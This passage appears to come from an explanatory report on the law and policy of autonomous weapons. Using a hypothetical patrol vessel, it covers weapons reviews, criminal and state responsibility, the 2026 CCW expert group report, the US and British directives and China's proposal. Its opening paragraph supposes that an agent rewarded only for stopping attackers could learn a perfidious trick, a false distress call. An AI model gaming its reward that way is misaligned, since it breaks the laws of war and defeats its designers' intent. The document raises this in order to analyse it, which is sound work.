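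The system might also learn illegal tricks. Decoys and false information are usually lawful ruses, but killing attackers by pretending to be a civilian vessel is perfidy. An agent rewarded only for stopping attackers could learn that a false distress call brings them within range, so its designers would have to prohibit such tactics explicitly.

### What can a weapons review establish?

When parties to Additional Protocol I study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 requires them to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC considers these reviews essential for every state, including those not party to the Protocol.

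A reviewer can conclude that a weapon can be used lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances. The reviewer might approve the patrol vessel for use against fast military craft in a closed zone at sea, but not against small boats near a harbour. Approval doesn't make every later attack lawful, because each commander still has to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The reviewer can't approve a weapon if nobody can predict its behaviour. The ICRC says that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain its output well enough to direct it and limit its effects. It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning after activation, since the version used in an attack may differ from the one reviewed. If engineers retrain the software between missions and freeze it before each one, the reviewer at least has a fixed version to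 examine. Any change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review.

It is harder to say whether new weights require a review. They change which boats the vessel fires on, so under the ICRC's test they seem to require one every time. But Omand compares weights to rules of engagement, and a crewed warship doesn't need a new weapons review whenever those rules change.

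The reviewer could reasonably approve a range of civilian weights. In the earlier calculation, weights from 10 to 25 make the vessel fire only if the boat is at least 80% to 91% likely to be hostile. A weight of 2 would let it fire at 45%, when the boat is more likely to be harmless than hostile. The software could reject that weight, while a legal adviser checked each commander's choice within the approved range. The range is illustrative, and even a 91% threshold would not settle whether there was too much doubt in a particular case.

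Reviews also depend on the quality of the tests behind them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces' adoption of AI is outpacing the testing needed to use it lawfully.

### The state

If the vessel unlawfully kills the fishermen, the state that sent it is responsible. Under the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. Nobody has to prove that an individual intended the deaths, so the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the vessel's autonomous software.

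This responsibility can be hard to enforce. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families, but it did not admit legal liability. The payment came eight years after the attack and depended on a settlement between the two governments.

### The commander

To convict a person of a war crime, a court needs proof about their state of mind, and carelessness alone is not enough. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", or to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive harm. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which can include awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" also covers recklessness, which means consciously accepting a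 serious risk.

The consequences for the patrol commander would probably look like this:

| What she did before the vessel killed the fishermen | Did the state break the law? | Did she commit a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Took every feasible precaution, but an unforeseeable fault occurred | Disputed; perhaps not | No |
| Carelessly failed to check a fishing chart | Yes | Probably not |
| Knew it often attacked fishing boats and activated it anyway | Yes | Possibly, if recklessness is enough |
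| Set it to attack fishing boats | Yes | Yes |

Test results make the line between risk and knowledge harder to draw. Suppose the commander knows that the vessel wrongly attacks one harmless boat in 1,000, and 5,000 fishing boats will pass during its deployment. She should expect about five wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. She could answer that she meant every shot for an attacker, and that anyone planning a long air campaign can also predict some mistakes. The more precisely testers measure the error rate, the harder it is for her to deny knowing about the risk.

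Command responsibility, which lawyers often mention here, concerns crimes by subordinates. Under the Protocol, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing a breach and they did not take feasible steps to stop it. A patrol vessel can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't directly cover the officer who activates it. She is responsible for her own attack. The doctrine could apply to her admiral if he knew that she kept sending a faulty vessel into fishing grounds and let her continue.

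The Cove describes an imagined Australian officer who has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise an algorithm-assisted strike. The officer makes the right decision, but has to invent a way of making it because nobody has set out the standard. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires compliance with article 36 on weapons reviews. But such a review doesn't set out how much the officer should check in 90 seconds, and a court might later have to decide whether the officer checked enough.

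### The operator and the developer

An operator who approves a shot has helped decide on the attack and can be criminally responsible if she knows the people aboard the boat are civilians. If she only supervises, she should stop the shot once she realises the target is wrong. But if she had only 16 seconds for each of five boats, the people who gave her that task may be more at fault than she is.

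Developers are further from the attack, and a programmer who wrote the detector years before the war usually has neither the knowledge nor the intent that a war crime requires. He could be liable if he knew that a force planned to use his software against civilians and helped it to do so. A company that hid failed tests might face fraud or liability claims, but American courts largely shield military contractors when the government approved the design, the product matched it and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. The fishermen's families might therefore struggle to sue the company even if a design fault caused the deaths.

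### The responsibility gap

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons. He reasoned that programmers may have warned users about the system's limits, and they can't predict everything a learning machine will do. The commander's orders don't determine the machine's choices, so blaming her for those choices becomes less fair as the machine becomes more independent. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

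An article in Responsible Statecraft similarly objects that nobody can summon an AI system before a court. It applies this objection to American strikes in the war in Iran, although a Pentagon official maintained that a person was always in the loop for critical decisions. If so, there were people to question, but it would be difficult to establish what they knew.

The simplest reply to Sparrow is that the commander is responsible because she chose to release a weapon she couldn't predict. We blame people who let a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even though they didn't choose whom it would bite. This reply is convincing if she knew about the danger, but less so if years of good results had given her good reason to trust the weapon.

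Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance. That would guarantee that someone answers for the deaths, but it wouldn't give the officer any more control over the weapon, so the officer could become a willing scapegoat.

Others point out that people also cause deaths in war for which no individual deserves punishment. A well-trained crew can make a reasonable mistake, and responsibility in a large organisation is often spread among many people. This weakens Sparrow's premise, since a just war could hardly require a culprit for every accident. But it doesn't justify designing systems that make culprits harder to find.

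The gap is narrow for a rule-based vessel, because investigators can ask who wrote each condition and who sent the vessel there. It is widest for weapons that keep learning and act in ways nobody expected, but if the ICRC is right, using those is already unlawful, and anyone who knowingly deploys one is at fault. That leaves the well-tested system that fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. The state could still compensate the families, even if it had broken no law and there was nobody to punish.

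In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the moral burden should stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. He adds that they may also be to blame for refusing to use AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. For example, a commander who relies on a tired lookout when a tested camera is available may have to explain that choice.

### Does the commander who set the weights answer for the result?

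In Engelsberg Ideas, Omand says the "commander who set the weights" is accountable when the machine gets it wrong. He regards this as one of the strongest arguments for his proposal, because the machine logs the weights.

The log would be valuable evidence about her state of mind, because few other military decisions leave such a clear record of how much someone valued a civilian's life. If she had given a civilian death a hundredth of the weight of a sailor's, a prosecutor could use that number to argue that she had accepted civilian deaths. A weight of 22.5 would help her defence, because the vessel would then fire only if the chance that the boat was hostile was above 90%.

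But she is not always the one to blame for a wrongful attack. If an engineer entered an uncorrected detector score as a probability, the vessel could kill the fishermen even if she had chosen her weights carefully. If headquarters issued standard weights and ordered her to use them, the officers who wrote and approved those weights should answer for them. And if the weights had gone out of date, investigators would need to find out who knew and whether anyone could have updated the vessel.

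## What have states agreed or ordered about human control?

Lawyers disagree about how much of an attack a commander may decide in advance, and a court may not rule on the question for years. Governments can act sooner, either by agreeing on rules or by giving orders to their own forces. So far they have agreed on a non-binding text that calls for human control but leaves room for dispute about how close to the attack a person must be.

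### The expert group's report

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols, which are separate agreements on particular kinds of weapon, ban or restrict those considered indiscriminate or too injurious. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning provisions that could later go into an agreement. They did not decide whether that agreement would be binding.

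The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock", which in diplomacy means letting a meeting run past its last official day.

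The adopted report is easy to confuse with its drafts. The United Nations' disarmament office lists the final report alongside a "rolling text" of December 2025, a draft of 7 July 2026 and a revised draft of 3 September (UNODA, 2026). Commentators often quote the drafts, but delegates changed important provisions on the last day.

### Which weapons the definition covers

The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applied if the target's parameters were set beforehand or if the weapon was used only to damage objects. A patrol vessel that fired only at engines would therefore have counted.

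A few hours before the adoption, the Chair put on record how the group understood the final definition. According to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, whether a weapon counts depends on what it can do. The group had rejected proposals based on the purpose of a weapon's design or its main function. On this reading, the patrol vessel would count if its software could pick a boat and fire on it by itself, even if the navy normally required an operator to approve each shot.

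The Chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they describe only a class of targets, and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon is within the definition. For example, an order to fire on any fast, silent boat that crosses the 2 km line describes a class.

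The Pentagon's definitions draw almost the same line, and neither set settles the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

Campaigners disagreed about the result. Human Rights Watch listed the definition among the report's positive elements, while Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that a rights group thought the definition appeared to have been weakened. Governments also give up little by accepting a broad definition if the duties attached to it mostly repeat existing law.

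### What the text prohibits

The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires in the circumstances. The July draft kept this second rule, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it essential. The final text probably keeps the rule in substance, since Human Rights Watch reports that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

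This rule applies to each use of a weapon, so the same one can be permitted in one place and prohibited in another. A navy that had tested the patrol vessel only in open water could perhaps anticipate its effects there, but not at the mouth of a fishing harbour.

The group dropped a broader duty before the last day. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the Chair explained that he had removed the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also leaves out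 references to design and development, so it gives less guidance to the company that builds the patrol vessel than to the navy that uses it.

The ICRC proposed two further limits. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The second was to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The December draft included a similar restriction, to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but the July draft did not.

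In the patrol case, the second proposal would matter more, because it would rule out firing autonomously on an ordinary motor boat. Although four people are aboard the boat, the vessel's makers could argue that the ban on targeting people does not apply, because the vessel's target profile describes a boat.

### How the wording on human control changed

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had objected to this phrase in 2025, arguing that it was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the words "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

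The July draft referred to human judgement and control. By the final week, this had become "control and human judgment", so "human" described only judgment. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a Human Rights Watch speaker had asked states on 1 September to keep "human" linked to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier order but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control. None of these versions contains the word "meaningful", which campaigners had demanded since 2013.

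The practical measures matter more than the word order. Human Rights Watch's statement described four in the July draft:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical;
- limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- assurances that only a person can change the target and mission settings;
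- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

A limit on the number of engagements can reduce the harm from a mistake that nobody has noticed. In the earlier example, which uses illustrative figures, the patrol vessel fired on ten boats and killed 28 civilians on average. If it had needed new permission after two engagements, it would have killed an average of 5.6 civilians before someone reviewed its record. But it also would not have fired on a third boat, even a hostile one, until someone renewed its permission.

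The rule on mission settings changed several times. The December version barred a weapon from "significantly" modifying its own settings without a person, including by learning during the mission. Just before the adoption, Türkiye said the paragraph would still allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within settings a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system changing its own mission settings among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The rule therefore seems to have been removed, or to have lost most of its content, in the final hours.

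This is a serious gap. According to France, the agreed text does not require engineers to lock the settings, though they can still do so, and a navy can require them to.

The December wording on deactivation was also looser than it may appear. States were to ensure that a weapon could be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A vessel with no working link could therefore comply by disabling its own gun after a set time. That would keep it from firing all night, but an operator who saw a child in the boat before then could not stop it.

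Delegates described the adopted measures in more general terms. The Chair told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and includes measures to support it. Panama complained that some of the practical guidance was missing. The main changes, as far as delegates and campaigners described them, were:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
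|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Limits on targets, time and area | Included | Included | The Chair mentioned measures for control but did not list them |
| Changes to mission settings | No significant change without a person | Only a person may change them | Limits absent, according to France |
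| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Included | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Understanding the system | Testing, training and guidance | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Those four terms removed; use and effects must be understandable |

The last row describes a loss of detail. In the talks, one delegation said that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, which made them hard to agree on. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegation argued that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, a requirement that engineers could turn into a test. The Chair's revised draft of 3 September instead required that the system "can be understood", because he thought it difficult to ensure that anyone does understand it. A navy might claim to meet this standard by providing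 a good manual, even if the operator has never read it.

### One text, several readings

States accepted the report partly because they could interpret it in different ways. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. It also said that "must" in the text reflects only duties that a state already has. In Türkiye's view, the report should not become the basis of a binding agreement.

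At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Austria took the same report as a basis for negotiating a treaty, although it said that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

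The American delegation praised the group for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law. Its tone had changed since March, when it refused to use the words "human control". The delegation still wanted more discussion of how existing law applies and of when a state should review a modified weapon.

Italy said that people can exercise human judgement and control "directly or indirectly". The patrol vessel could fire at 03:00 without anyone looking at the boat if setting limits the evening before counts as indirect control, but not if control requires a person to judge that boat. The report therefore leaves the central dispute about human control open, even though every member state accepted the text.

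Consensus still has some value. The United States, Russia, China and India have accepted a definition and the principle that complying with the law requires human judgement. A government that later claimed its weapons could comply without human judgement would have to explain why it had joined the consensus.

### Two more years of talks

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. But the convention takes decisions by consensus, so one objection can block a decision to negotiate.

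Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed opening negotiations, but did not succeed. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Under the new mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews. A binding protocol is one possibility.

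The outcome is closer to what the United States wanted than to what the seven states proposed. In September the United States had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia had also asked for a new mandate for the expert group. Reuters reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Campaigners blamed both countries for blocking stronger language.

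Supporters of a treaty had warned against this kind of delay. Austria said in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of debate and suggested limiting the meetings to at most five days if they would do nothing more. The mandate goes slightly further than discussion because it requires the group to produce an instrument, but another non-binding text could meet that requirement.

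The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants such an instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It also pointed to a resolution that a General Assembly committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

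Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said one was still possible.

States that want a treaty could negotiate it in another forum, where no single country has a veto. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and the resulting ban has more than 160 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The same could happen with autonomous weapons. A treaty joined only by states that want one would not bind the states most likely to use these weapons, though it could still affect them, for instance by making some companies reluctant to build the weapons. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks out of the convention, partly because the convention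 brings together states with very different military capabilities.

### The American directive

The Pentagon can set its own rules without waiting for the talks. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the testing described earlier and a review by senior officials.

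Most autonomous weapons go through that review before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive exempts some weapons, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption fits Phalanx but not the patrol vessel, because the vessel is a separate, uncrewed platform and the approaching boat may be carrying civilians. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

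The United States has deliberately kept "appropriate levels" flexible. An American statement to the United Nations in 2016, cited by Just Security, said that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Flexibility makes sense when one policy must cover both a missile two seconds away and a boat five minutes away. But it makes compliance hard for outsiders to check, since they rarely know what level the reviewers considered appropriate or why.

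Just Security interprets the directive to mean that American forces are not currently authorised to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. Just Security also knows of no reports that they have deployed such weapons. The directive does not ban them, and some projects could eventually meet the definition, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

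### An order to update it

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, as part of a broader aim to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare. Just Security argued that the directive needed clearer definitions more than it needed rewriting. It called on the Pentagon to clarify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets under the directive, and where AI agents that plan operations fit within it.

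The deadline had passed by the end of September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the provisions described above may no longer be current. Even a small change, such as widening the exemption for defending crewed ships to cover uncrewed escorts, could mean that the patrol vessel no longer needs a senior review.

### What the targeting doctrine adds

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The directive governs which weapons they may develop and field, so the doctrine's prediction that the force "may" need completely autonomous systems does not authorise anyone to field one.

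The doctrine's warnings are stronger than the headlines about it suggested. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use.

The doctrine also says that relying exclusively on AI raises moral and legal dilemmas, and that the armed forces need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to deal with them, but it does not supply any. It says that machines may one day initiate actions while people monitor them, but does not specify how long a person should have to stop an action, or which actions it means. These could range from turning a camera towards the boat to firing on it.

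Outsiders cannot easily check how the doctrine handles these questions because the Pentagon has not released the current version, although it is unclassified. The latest public version dates from 2018.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in February 2026 over limits on the use of its model, Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. Its tools were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to NDTV, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A Pentagon official later said that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but Anthropic wanted a limit on what the Pentagon could do. A supplier's limit can be stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after review. It is also easier to avoid, because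 it covers only that supplier's product and a government can buy from someone else.

### Britain and China

The Ministry of Defence published Britain's main policy document on the subject, JSP 936, in 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for the people who develop, buy and use it, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for applying them. It covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice.

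The principles come from a 2022 policy that opposes weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that policy, involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. Britain accepts the kind of advance control that some campaigners reject. A British patrol vessel could in principle fire without an operator's approval if officials considered its limits adequate for those waters. In Geneva, Britain welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but its September statement did not call for a treaty.

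China has proposed a ban that sounds stricter but may cover hardly any real weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expect of them. The paper seems to imply that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. If so, a stop button would be enough to exempt the patrol vessel, even if nobody had time to press it.

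China has not said much about how its own forces would apply this distinction. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China commits to human control in its rhetoric but leaves ample room for interpretation. At the September meeting, China supported developing rules further under the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say what the rules should contain.

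Britain and China both allow humans to exercise control in advance, but they differ most clearly in what outsiders can examine. Britain's JSP 936 assigns duties to specific officials, and Parliament can ask whether they have carried them out. China's paper describes weapons that other states should agree to prohibit, but it gives no comparable public account of who approves a Chinese weapon or on what evidence.

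### Would these texts permit weapons that weigh values or plan strategically?

None of these texts, as described above, prohibits software from weighing civilian harm against military effect, or from predicting how an adversary will respond. They regulate what a weapon can do and how people control it, so whether either method complies with them depends on how a navy uses it.

A patrol vessel with fixed weights could probably satisfy the expert group's report if the report is read permissively. A commander sets the weights, which Italy and Türkiye might accept as indirect control, and engineers can calculate when the vessel will fire. States that want a person to judge each attack would object. The July draft would have further supported their objection because it referred to a person assessing ethical considerations, but that reference was later removed.

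A vessel that derived new weights from its own data would be harder to justify. The July draft would have required a person to approve any change to the mission settings. The adopted report apparently omits this requirement, so an objector would have to argue that nobody could anticipate the vessel's effects.

That argument is strongest against strategic reasoning, because a system that adapts its tactics to each opponent may act in ways its commander has never seen. A navy could reduce the problem by letting the software choose only among warnings and manoeuvres and requiring an operator to approve any shot at the boat.

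| Text | Weapon that weighs values | Weapon that plans strategically | Planning software that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's report | Possible if people control it and can anticipate its effects | Same test, but harder to pass | Outside the definition unless it is part of a weapon |
| American directive (2023) | Possible after testing and, usually, senior review | Same, with much harder testing | Unclear |
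| American targeting doctrine (2026) | Gives no specific guidance | Expects AI to initiate some actions in future | Encourages AI support for targeting |
| British policy | Possible with context-appropriate human involvement | Same | Covered by JSP 936 |
| China's 2022 paper | Acceptable if people can stop it | Learning beyond expectations counts against it | Not addressed |

The last column matters most in the near future, because armed forces already use language models as advisers. Under the American definitions, a captain who approves a plan that software has ranked first has selected the target, even if she knew little about the alternatives. The weapon that carries out the plan can therefore count as semi-autonomous. British policy at least makes someone responsible for the planning software, but the definitions negotiated in Geneva concern the weapon that fires.
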